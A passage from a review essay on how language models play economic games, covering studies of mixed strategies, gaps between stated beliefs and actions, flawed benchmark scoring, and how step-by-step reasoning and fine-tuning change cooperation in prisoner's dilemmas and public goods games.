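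Kindness can't explain DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.1 in the competitive game. Each score is based on only 30 answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3 Opus's competitive score from 1.1 to 4.3 but lowered GPT-4o's from 1.5 to 0.5. Jia and colleagues compared models with people in only one additional game, where 17 of the model configurations scored higher than the human participants.

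### Games that require random choices

In matching pennies, any predictable player loses, so the equilibrium requires both players to randomise. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used an unequal version. Row wants to match Column's choice, Column wants to avoid a match, and one of Row's prizes is much larger than the others:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
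| **Row plays Bottom** | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, however large Row's prize is. If Row plays Top with probability q, Column expects 10q + 20(1 − q) from Left and 20q + 10(1 − q) from Right, and these are equal only when q is one half. The $80 prize instead affects Column, who should play Left only one time in eight because that makes Row indifferent between Top and Bottom.

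Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models. When they played as Row and reasoned before answering, all six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In the original human experiment, 96% of participants did the same. An opponent who knows this can play Right every time, leaving Row with about $10 a game instead of the $18.75 it can expect in equilibrium.

Row's choice of Top departs from equilibrium, but it is the best reply to at least some of the models in the same study. As Column, Luna chose Left in 23% of replies, well above one in eight. Against a player like that, Top earns Row about $26 and Bottom about $18.

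Foster also tested whether models can choose randomly, by telling them to pick one letter with a stated probability, with no opponent or prizes. No model did this reliably, even when it could see its earlier choices. A tool that supplied random numbers helped a lot with this task, but most of the models were still exploitable in the game because they had also chosen the wrong probabilities. Averages can hide a failure to randomize. In a version where both of Row's options were equally attractive, one model picked the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies, but its average was still 50% because Foster had listed each action first equally often.

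Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared six models with people in rock-paper-scissors. A win with rock paid 4 points and any other win paid 3, which changes the equilibrium from playing each move a third of the time to playing paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The unequal payoffs help distinguish players who work out the equilibrium from those who pick each move equally often. A player's choice depended significantly on the outcome of the previous round for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs, and an opponent can use this dependence to predict the player's next move.

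They then had the models play two bots that follow simple rules. One repeats its move after a win and, after a loss, switches to the move that beats its last one. Against this bot, the models won 4.5 more rounds than they lost, and people won 2.0 more than they lost. The other bot repeats its move after a loss, so a player who has beaten it once can keep winning by repeating the winning move. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of this bot, but the models finished 6.4 behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 20 behind. A player choosing at random would break even on average, so the models had evidently fallen into patterns that the bot happened to beat.

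Zheng and colleagues conclude that models use some of the same shortcuts as people but apply them more rigidly. In their prisoner's dilemmas, for example, the models cooperated more when further rounds were possible, as people do.

### Knowing the answer without playing it

Foster cites a 2025 study by Silva in which models correctly stated the equilibrium of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but did not play it. Models can state these equilibria because they are textbook facts, but fail to play them because that requires random choices, which models make poorly. But similar gaps appear in games where the best action is a single definite move.

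*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) divides a decision into observing what has happened, forming a belief about what is hidden, and acting on that belief. The researchers studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-option games, a form of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. To measure beliefs, they trained simple statistical formulas, called probes, to predict the hidden fact from the model's internal activity just before it chose. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the model's answers to direct questions.

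The observing step worked well only for simple inferences. The probes for the larger models identified an opponent's type more than 75% of the time when this required one inference, but less than 65% when it required two.

The model lost much more at the acting step. In the two-option games, the opponent followed fixed probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the best reply to the belief they had decoded. This reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's choices closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. Acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

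The decoded belief was close to a simple tally of past moves, since a formula trained on the list of those moves in the prompt predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. This simplicity makes the models' failure to use the belief more striking. The same gap between belief and action appeared when the models stated their beliefs in words, so the result doesn't depend on the probes. However, the prompt asked for a single letter with no reasoning, which may have made it harder for the models to use the tally.

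In the example prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, option B earns the model more whatever the opponent does, while option A always gives the opponent more, so a model that picks A might be generous. Other evidence suggests a weak link between belief and action. The models tended to favour particular letters, and altering their internal activity to represent a different belief often changed their choices little. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the choices much more, but did not consistently raise the payoffs.

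Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, used zero-sum games, where generosity is an unlikely motive. Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five games, including two small versions of poker and Liar's Dice. At each decision, they asked the model in a separate request what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or position. The models' actions were best replies to these beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choices. Equilibrium play varied with the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. In 10 of these, the model's action never varied.

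Kingston and colleagues point out that the model may have acted on a different belief from the one it stated, because the two requests described the opponent differently. So they claim only that the model's outputs are inconsistent with each other. The models are also small, and larger ones may do better.

When a model says that defection earns more and then cooperates, simple ignorance can't explain its choice. The model may prefer to cooperate, but it could also be failing to base its move on its own correct statement, since the same mismatch occurs in games that offer no opportunity for kindness.

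A better test would ask the same model for the best reply in both kinds of game. If the model acts on its answer when the players' interests are opposed but not in the dilemma, a preference for cooperation becomes a much more likely explanation. Two findings suggest such a preference. Affonso found that 25 models play much alike in competitive games but differ widely in cooperation, and Pal and colleagues found that three models opened with defection once the prompt told them to maximise their points. But the models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested were far from equilibrium in most of the 48 random games, so a general lack of competence remains a plausible explanation for those models.

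### When the test is wrong

Some apparent failures of reasoning come from errors in the experiment. In March 2026 two researchers published a set of game-theoretic measures for language models, based on 1,855 games among seven models. They later checked their results against the raw transcripts and withdrew many of them. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) describes what went wrong.

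One error in the first version of the paper was to compare the models' cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the backward-induction prediction, which assumes that players know how many rounds there will be. The game always lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the number of the current round. The models' sustained cooperation, in 89% to 95% of valid answers, therefore isn't evidence of whether they can reason backwards.

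A second error made models appear to use strategies they had not chosen. The researchers limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and some reasoning models used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program that read the replies then filled in a default move without reporting it. In the prisoner's dilemma the default was to defect, and these defaults made up 78% of the moves recorded for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The first version had described Kimi K2's play as well-timed strategic defection.

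The auction results had the opposite problem, because the program's default answer was the equilibrium bid. Two bidders each had a private value for an item, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Bidding less increases the profit from winning but makes winning less likely. If the rival's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100 and the rival bids half of it, a bid of b (up to 50) wins with probability b/50. A bidder with value v then has an expected profit of (v − b) × b/50, which is largest when b is half of v, so in equilibrium both bidders bid half their value. The default replaced 89% of Kimi K2's answers, so a model that had mostly failed to answer looked like a perfect bidder. Among the five models with enough valid bids to rate, GPT-4o-mini did far worse than the other four, which performed similarly.

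The equilibrium reported for one game was wrong. Players received a number from 1 to 6, claimed that number or a higher one, and could challenge each other's claims. The first version reported that bluffing with low numbers converged to an equilibrium rate of 34%. The researchers later calculated that, in the equilibrium of the game as programmed, players bluff with a 1 or 2 and tell the truth with anything higher, so the bluffing rate for numbers up to 3 is two thirds. The apparent convergence came largely from empty answers, which the program had recorded as honest claims. In the valid answers, the models' bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%.

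The corrections make it hard to accept a score for strategic reasoning without knowing what the prompt said about the game's horizon and how the researchers handled missing answers. Reasoning models are the most likely to leave answers missing, because their hidden reasoning can use up the whole reply.

### A proof that reasoning agents can approach equilibrium

Kang (2026) argues in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that models can come close to equilibrium in the long run without special training in strategy. The proof extends an economics result about players who learn while playing an infinitely repeated game.

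Each agent starts with beliefs about which strategies its opponents might be using, and these beliefs must give some weight to the true strategies. The agent sees every move and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, so its forecasts of actual play become accurate. In the economists' version, the agent always makes the best reply to its beliefs. Kang assumes instead that it draws one possible opponent strategy at random, in proportion to its current probability, and replies to that, which is closer to how a language model produces answers. As evidence accumulates, the strategies it draws predict play more accurately, so its replies become nearly optimal. When every agent replies almost optimally to accurate forecasts, their play is close to a Nash equilibrium.

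The proof covers only games in which at least one player can commit to a single action, let the opponent make its best reply, and still get at least the lowest payoff the opponent could force on it. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies, because a player who commits to defecting gets 1, the lowest payoff an opponent can force on it. Rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies don't qualify, because any player who commits to one move loses. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for the games that need random choices, where the models did worst.

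The theorem doesn't determine whether agents in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma reach a cooperative equilibrium or constant defection, so it doesn't predict that cooperation will disappear. Kang shows separately that agents who predict only the next move and reply to it will end up at an equilibrium of the single round, which in the dilemma is mutual defection. Agents who think further ahead can sustain cooperation. So if the theorem applies, better reasoning could either increase or reduce cooperation. The theorem doesn't directly apply to one-shot games or games with a known last round.

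Kang tested the predictions with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B playing each other in five repeated games, and reports that the results confirmed them. But the agent that satisfied the theorem's conditions followed a purpose-built procedure for sampling opponent strategies and comparing plans, so the experiment is better evidence about that procedure than about what an unaided model would do. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models they studied became worse at Bayesian updating as a game went on. In the two-option games, the correlation between the models' internal updates and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value by round ten, whereas the theorem requires learning to keep working indefinitely.

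## The effect of step-by-step reasoning on cooperation

If models cooperate because they reason too little about the game, more reasoning should make them cooperate less. This prediction is clearest in a one-shot dilemma, because in a game that may last many rounds, better reasoning could lead to either cooperation or defection.

### Adding reasoning steps to GPT-4o

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a public goods game as one of four players. It received 100 points and could keep them or contribute them all to a shared pot that doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Requiring it to write five or six reasoning steps first cut cooperation by about 60%, and with 15 steps the cooperation rate was 33%.

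In one five-step example, GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared them, considered uncertainty, and ensured its self-interest. It adopted the goal of maximising its points although the prompt had not told it to, so the extra steps may have changed its goal as well as how well it calculated.

In a second test, the researchers let GPT-4o answer and then told it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut cooperation by 57.7%. A request to answer again can suggest that the first answer was wrong, so the drop may not be due to reflection alone. Repeating the question without telling the model to reflect would show how much this suggestion matters.

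Li and Shirado's paper takes its title from a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, in which people who decided faster contributed more. Researchers still dispute what that result means. Li and Shirado offer two explanations that their experiments don't test. They think training on human preferences makes a model's immediate answer generous. They also suggest that reasoning techniques may lead models to treat games as zero-sum, because poker programs inspired some of those techniques.

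### Four developers' models with and without reasoning

They then compared models from four developers, running each model 100 times in each game. Each cell of the table below gives the result without reasoning, then with it.

| | Dictator gift | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, then o1** | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking** | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
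| **DeepSeek-V3, then R1** | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then with extended thinking** | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Step-by-step reasoning greatly changed how often OpenAI's and Google's models cooperated but had very little effect on Claude. DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without it. So models can defect without explicit reasoning and can keep cooperating when they use it. The prompts said that future interaction was uncertain, so a model that cooperated may have been taking possible later rounds into account.

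Gifts in the dictator game were smaller with reasoning in all four pairs of models, but the reasoning models were not entirely selfish. They still gave away 28% to 42% of their points, while a self-interested player would give nothing. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28%, although it never cooperated in either dilemma.

Pessimism about the other player could explain that combination. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 300 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player with Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion (a = 1, b = 0.6) would cooperate only if it thought the other player was at least 83% likely to cooperate. Reasoning may therefore have made some models less trusting as well as less generous.

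Li and Shirado also let the models pay 6 points to take 30 from an offender. In one game, the offender had kept its points after the model shared, and in the other, it had taken points from a third player. o1 punished less often than GPT-4o in both games, with 4 trials against 13 in the first and 59 against 98 in the second. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its counterpart. But DeepSeek-R1 punished the offender on the third player's behalf in all 100 trials, compared with 95 for DeepSeek-V3. It also demanded at least 22% on average in the ultimatum game, where DeepSeek-V3 demanded 10%. A player who cared only about its own points would not punish or make such demands unless it expected to gain from its reputation later.

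The order of the options may have affected some results, because Option A always meant cooperating or punishing. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it at least 96% of the time in all four two-option games. Concern for others and a habit of picking the first option would explain these choices equally well. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each mostly chose Option B in at least one game, so neither had such a fixed habit.

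### Ten rounds in mixed groups

Li and Shirado tested how the difference develops over time by putting GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. They ran 100 groups of each composition and didn't tell the models in advance that the game would repeat. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These numbers appear to be the whole group's gain beyond the points it was given. The maximum possible gain was 4,000.

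In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by sharing in GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. The two models also became more alike over the rounds, as GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more. In groups with two copies of each model, cooperation fell from about 57% to below 50%.

The o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time throughout, which is close to the one-round equilibrium. But the players didn't know when the game would end, so cooperation could also have been in their interest. o1 may have correctly worked out the best choice for a single round and missed the more profitable long-run plan. When it played with GPT-4o, its contributions rose, which suggests that it was responding to the other players rather than always free-riding.

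### Which models paid to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would enforce cooperation at their own expense. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to contribute to that group's project. Contributions grew by 60% and the group shared the total equally, so if all seven copies were in one group, a contributor got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed.

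In one of the two groups, members could also reward or punish each other using a separate allowance of 20 tokens. Each token spent either gave another player one token or took three away from them. The prompts did not include a goal.

| | Average contribution | Share of choices to join the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Punishments per player per round (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
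| **People, 2006 experiment** | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 1 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 1 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 0.5 |
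| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 1 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published payoffs. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the players' total, a reward only moves a token between players, and a punishment destroys four tokens. Once contributions are counted, any shortfall in the total therefore shows how much the players punished.

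Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people mostly punished. GPT-4o hardly punished at all. o3-mini at high effort punished the most, and its copies earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Reasoning therefore did not stop models from paying to punish. Punishing may still be selfish, because the punisher may gain if the others contribute more in later rounds.

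Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models become free-riders, and o1-mini fits that description well. Its contributions collapsed over the game, and 69% of them were 5 tokens or fewer. But at low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini kept contributing roughly half its tokens, and at medium effort it always contributed more than 5. Its average contribution also rose with each increase in effort, though the evidence for that trend is thin because the high-effort result comes from a single run. The o1-preview result also comes from a single run.

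The written explanations offer some evidence that weak reasoning causes cooperation. In one, Llama writes that contributing all 20 tokens will maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. This is wrong, because a player who contributes 20 tokens to a seven-player project gets back less than 5. Llama adds that a large contribution might earn it rewards, which could be a sound reason. o1-mini correctly writes that it will earn the most by contributing nothing when nobody can punish it. Both explanations give a higher payoff as the goal, and they differ mainly in the calculation. Across all the explanations, however, the models that became more cooperative gave cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than those that became less cooperative.

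### Responding to the partner

More recent reasoning models cooperate often with certain partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two generations of models play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas, described as a choice between investing in a green or a blue project. Players got 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 2 and the defector got 7.

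The partner was a program that followed one of two rules. Under the generous rule, it always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. Under the extortionate rule, it cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating while keeping its own payoff higher than the other player's. Before the game, the models read that the partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. After each round, they saw a picture of the partner's facial expression.

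| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall cooperation, by model** | 43% to 57% | 52% to 57% |
| **With a generous partner** | 74% | 91% |
| **With a partner reputed to be cooperative** | 59% | 62% |
| **With a partner reputed to be competitive** | 33% | 42% |

The newer models didn't cooperate less overall than the older ones, but their cooperation rate varied by 73 percentage points depending on the partner's behaviour, and was only 18% with an extortionate partner. Facial expressions had influenced the older models' choices but had no overall effect on those of the newer models.

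The three newer models differed sharply in the last round. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 last rounds, Gemini 3 Flash in 55, and GPT-5.2 in none. Gemini cooperated in 26 of 30 of these rounds when the partner had a cooperative reputation, but in only 9 of 30 when it had a competitive one. Reputation can't affect which choice has the higher payoff in the last round, so Gemini's choices look more like reciprocity than payoff maximization.

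GPT-5.2's behaviour may not carry over to other prompts. In Ye and colleagues' ten-round games, it usually cooperated in the last round when the instructions were in ordinary prose. De Melo and colleagues used its highest reasoning setting, but their story, payoffs and partners also differed from Ye and colleagues'.

Misreading the payoffs is unlikely to explain why Claude cooperated in the last round. In a control game where the cooperative choice always earned more, known as a harmony game, the three newer models cooperated every time. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often copying an uncooperative partner at their own expense. This suggests that some of their apparent reciprocity in the dilemma was imitation.

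They did almost as well with their thinking set to the minimum. The only exception was a game in which Claude switched to the worse option after its partner had chosen it four times in a row. Their better understanding therefore seems to come partly from their training, not only from longer thinking during the game. Six open-weight models, two of them sold as "thinking" versions, didn't reach full cooperation in the same game.

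### Making cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, changed the incentives themselves. They had six models play four one-shot dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and then added one of four mechanisms that can make cooperation an equilibrium:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with an 80% chance after each round.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but players can see what their new partner did before.
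- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them. A well-designed one cooperates if everyone delegates and otherwise defects.
- **Contracts:** players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract can remove the dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. If each player who cooperates collects 2 points from the other, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

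The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **One-shot** | 7% |
| **Repetition** | 59% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% |
| **Reputation, also the records of past partners** | 23% |
| **Mediation** | 70% |
| **Contracts** | 80% |

In the one-shot games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen3 model almost always defected. Gemini did so whether its reasoning was on or off. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, even though the researchers had it reason first. In some of its explanations, it identified one action as always better but still randomised to stay unpredictable.

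When the models cooperated under the mechanisms, they mostly justified it by their own payoff. This is good evidence that they can recognise when cooperation benefits them. It is weaker evidence of how reasoning affects a model's aims, because every prompt included an instruction to maximise the model's own points. Pal and colleagues found that a similar instruction was enough to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from opening with cooperation.

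Models also responded imprecisely to incentives. Raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made little difference to cooperation under repetition and was associated with less cooperation, not more, under reputation. Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, which defeats the purpose of a reputation system.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. This pressure eliminated the more cooperative models in the one-shot games, but raised cooperation to between 90% and 100% in games with repetition, mediation or contracts.

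### Selfishness or sensitivity to incentives

A selfish player who reasons well will still cooperate when a contract or the prospect of many more rounds makes it worthwhile. To tell whether reasoning makes a model selfish, researchers therefore need situations in which helping cannot benefit the player. Reasoning models differ in these situations. GPT-5.2 defected in every last round, as a selfish player would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up 2 points each time to cooperate with a generous partner, DeepSeek-R1 gave up some of its own payoff to punish on a stranger's behalf, and all four reasoning models in Li and Shirado's dictator game gave points away.

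Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems to reduce indiscriminate cooperation more reliably than it makes models selfish. Weak reasoning may partly explain why some older models cooperated so often, but it doesn't explain why capable models still differ so much when cooperating clearly lowers their own payoff and brings no later benefit. Those differences are easier to explain by dispositions the models learned in training.

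### What differs besides reasoning

Most of these comparisons involve different models. o1 had much more reward training than GPT-4o, and any part of that training could have changed how it treats other players. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their two generations also differ in size, data and safety training. They also asked the newer models to explain every choice, but left this out of the older models' main runs. Comparisons that keep the model fixed are more informative:

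| | Game | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | One-shot public goods | 96% | 33% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 96% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | One-shot dilemmas, told to maximise points | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| **o3-mini** | Repeated public goods, share contributed | 46% | 63% |

Reasoning greatly reduced cooperation only in GPT-4o, but when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason first, those models also went from full cooperation to little or none. All three are older models that weren't specially trained to reason. Gemini cooperated so little that its result can't show whether reasoning would have lowered cooperation under a prompt with no stated goal.

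The prompts may also have suggested what to aim for. Tewolde and colleagues stated the goal, and de Melo and colleagues told the models that points would be converted into lottery tickets, as they had been for human participants. A prompt that only mentions scores may imply a similar goal. Researchers could test this by telling a model to earn points for itself, telling it to earn points for the group, or stating no goal, while keeping the length of its reasoning the same.

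In two of the studies, another language model sorted the players' explanations into categories. This can show what the models wrote, but not whether those reasons affected their decisions. For o1-mini, the text was a justification the prompt had asked for, separate from the model's hidden reasoning. The GPT-4o experiment gives stronger evidence that reasoning affects decisions, because adding written steps changed the model's choice, but it doesn't show which step mattered. Researchers could test this by replacing the step about self-interest with one about the group's total and seeing whether GPT-4o goes back to contributing, much as Fish and colleagues edited the notes of their pricing agents.

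## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

Several researchers suggest that preference training makes models cooperative, including Araujo and Uhlig for very large ultimatum offers and Li and Shirado for GPT-4o's quick generosity, but they tested finished models. If this explanation is right, cooperation should rise during preference training. A direct test has to compare a base model with the versions that developers trained from it.

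An early comparison seemed to support the explanation. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) found that among GPT-3 models with instruction training, larger ones suggested actions closer to the fair behaviour people show in experimental games. GPT-3 models without that training showed no such trend, but their results are hard to interpret because a base model that only continues text may not really have been choosing an action.

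### Three training stages in seven model lines

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the model from each of seven openly published model lines: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after further preference or reward training. All 21 models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In four lines the last stage is direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate scoring model. Two lines use reinforcement learning from human feedback, and one, DeepSeekMath, uses reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

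The models played seven games with 84 payoff settings in total. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds. The prompt put the chance of another round at 99% and instructed the model to aim for the most points in the long run and to give a rationale before each choice.

The game closest to a prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with three players. In each round, a player starts with 2 points and can pay c to give b to each of the other two. Refusing always earns c more in that round. If all three follow grim trigger, each gains 2b − c per round. A player who stops paying gains 2b once and nothing afterwards, so continuing to pay is at least as good when

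(2b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ 2b, or δ ≥ c/2b.

The largest value of c/2b in the experiment is about 0.91, so at δ = 0.99 full cooperation can be an equilibrium at every payoff setting. Constant refusal is also always an equilibrium, so a drop in cooperation doesn't mean the models have moved closer to equilibrium play.

The table shows average cooperation with 40 visible rounds. In the shared-resource game, cooperating means taking less from a common stock. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player gives up some of their own payoff to contribute. In the assurance game, joining a project gives a higher payoff than staying out only if enough others join.

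| | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Donation** | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| **Public goods** | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| **Shared resource** | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| **Assurance** | 87% | 76% | 78% |

In the donation game, the base models' average cooperation rate stayed between 53% and 54% at all four ratios of benefit to cost, while the average after the last stage of fine-tuning was between 9% and 12%. With b and c both at 0.6, players earn an average of 2.32 points a round at a cooperation rate of 54% and 2.06 at a rate of 10%. Less cooperation doesn't always reduce payoffs. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer out of three is enough, and any others give up points without adding any benefit.

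These averages contradict the usual explanation because most of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training begins, and cooperation falls instead of rising.

### Disposition or indifference in the base models

The base models average 54%, but they play very differently from one another. The table gives each model line's cooperation rate at the three stages in order, again with 40 visible rounds.

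| | Donation | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| **SmolLM2 1.7B** | 100%, 10%, 5% | 100%, 38%, 36% |
| **DeepSeekMath 7B** | 96%, 9%, 4% | 99%, 36%, 4% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, then Tülu 3** | 89%, 14%, 6% | 98%, 38%, 30% |
| **Mistral 7B, then Zephyr** | 48%, 27%, 15% | 48%, 54%, 89% |
| **InternLM2 7B** | 42%, 31%, 35% | 37%, 39%, 46% |
| **Olmo 3 7B** | 2%, 0%, 1% | 10%, 7%, 13% |
| **Qwen3 8B, then Nemotron-Cascade** | 1%, 4%, 3% | 16%, 53%, 41% |

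InternLM2's base model seems indifferent to payoffs. Its cooperation rate stayed between 35% and 46% in all five games and at every payoff setting, including the assurance game, where everyone does best if everyone joins. In the random-error model, a player who ignores the payoffs cooperates half the time, and a slight preference for not cooperating would account for the lower rates observed. Mistral's base model also barely responded to changes in payoffs within a game, although it cooperated more in some games than in others.

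Three base models almost always cooperated in the donation game, but this may not reflect a general disposition to cooperate. SmolLM2's base model cooperated at least 99% of the time in all five games. The experiment also included the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount of money. If the claims differ, the lower claimant receives its claim plus a bonus, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus a penalty. High claims are the cooperative choice because both players gain if neither undercuts the other. On a scale from 0 for the lowest claim to 100 for the highest, SmolLM2's base model averaged only 4.

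A habit of picking the first option could explain both results if the prompts listed cooperation first and the claims in ascending order. A cooperative disposition can't easily explain both, since the base models of DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 also made fairly low claims, averaging 32 and 27. Swapping the options could test for such a habit, but Liu and colleagues do not report doing this. The internal lean towards "Cooperate" that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found in the base version of Llama-3-8B could also reflect either a cooperative disposition or a habit of picking the first option.

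The base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the newest of the seven, responded much more sensibly to the incentives. They almost never paid in the donation game but joined at least about 90% of the time in the assurance game. As the cost of volunteering rose, Olmo 3's volunteering rate fell from 83% to 30% and Qwen3's from 98% to 82%. Fine-tuning barely changed their play in the donation game.

The large average drop in the donation game therefore comes mainly from base models that weren't responding to the payoffs, so I would not describe it as the loss of a cooperative disposition. In the public goods game, the final version contributed more than the base model in four of the seven lines. The average still fell because the other three base models had contributed almost every time.

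Zephyr shows that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily produce a stable preference either. It contributed 89% of the time in the public goods game but gave only 15% of the time in the donation game. Its contributions stayed high even when giving up 0.6 points gave the other players 0.8 in total, or about 1.3 per point. In the donation game, it gave only 19% of the time when the others received 2.4 points for each point it gave up. A player with a fixed concern for others' points would be more willing to give in that donation game.

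### Longer histories and changing payoffs

*The Memory Curse*, which shares several authors with *COOPSHIFT*, found that models often cooperate less when they can see more past rounds. Liu and colleagues measured this effect at each training stage. Averaged over the trust game and the five games in the first table, showing models 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.9 after the last stage. The longer history lowered cooperation in all seven model lines at both later stages, but in only two of the base models. Most of the added sensitivity appears during supervised fine-tuning, and the further increase at the last stage could be due to chance.

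Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may change how readily models stop and resume cooperating, which could strengthen the cycle of retaliation that the earlier study described.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning makes models respond to the prompt, but this can account for only part of the pattern. SmolLM2's base model cooperated almost every time whatever the prompt, so a longer history couldn't change its play. After supervised fine-tuning, the longer history lowered its cooperation by 16.1 points. However, the effect also grew in the two lines whose base models already responded to payoffs. In Olmo 3, the longer history raised cooperation by 1.7 points in the base model and lowered it by 13.5 after supervised fine-tuning. In the Qwen3 line, the drop grew from 6.0 points to 10.9 and then 19.7. In InternLM2, the drop shrank from 7.6 points in the base model to less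 than 3 at the later stages.

On average, the fine-tuned models also responded more to payoffs. Cooperation in the public goods game fell by about 3 points in the base models, and by about 10 points in the models from each later training stage, as the cost of contributing a unit, minus the contributor's own return, rose from 0.2 to 0.6. Olmo 3 was again an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where its base model responded to the cost more than its fine-tuned versions did.

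### Single decisions and last rounds

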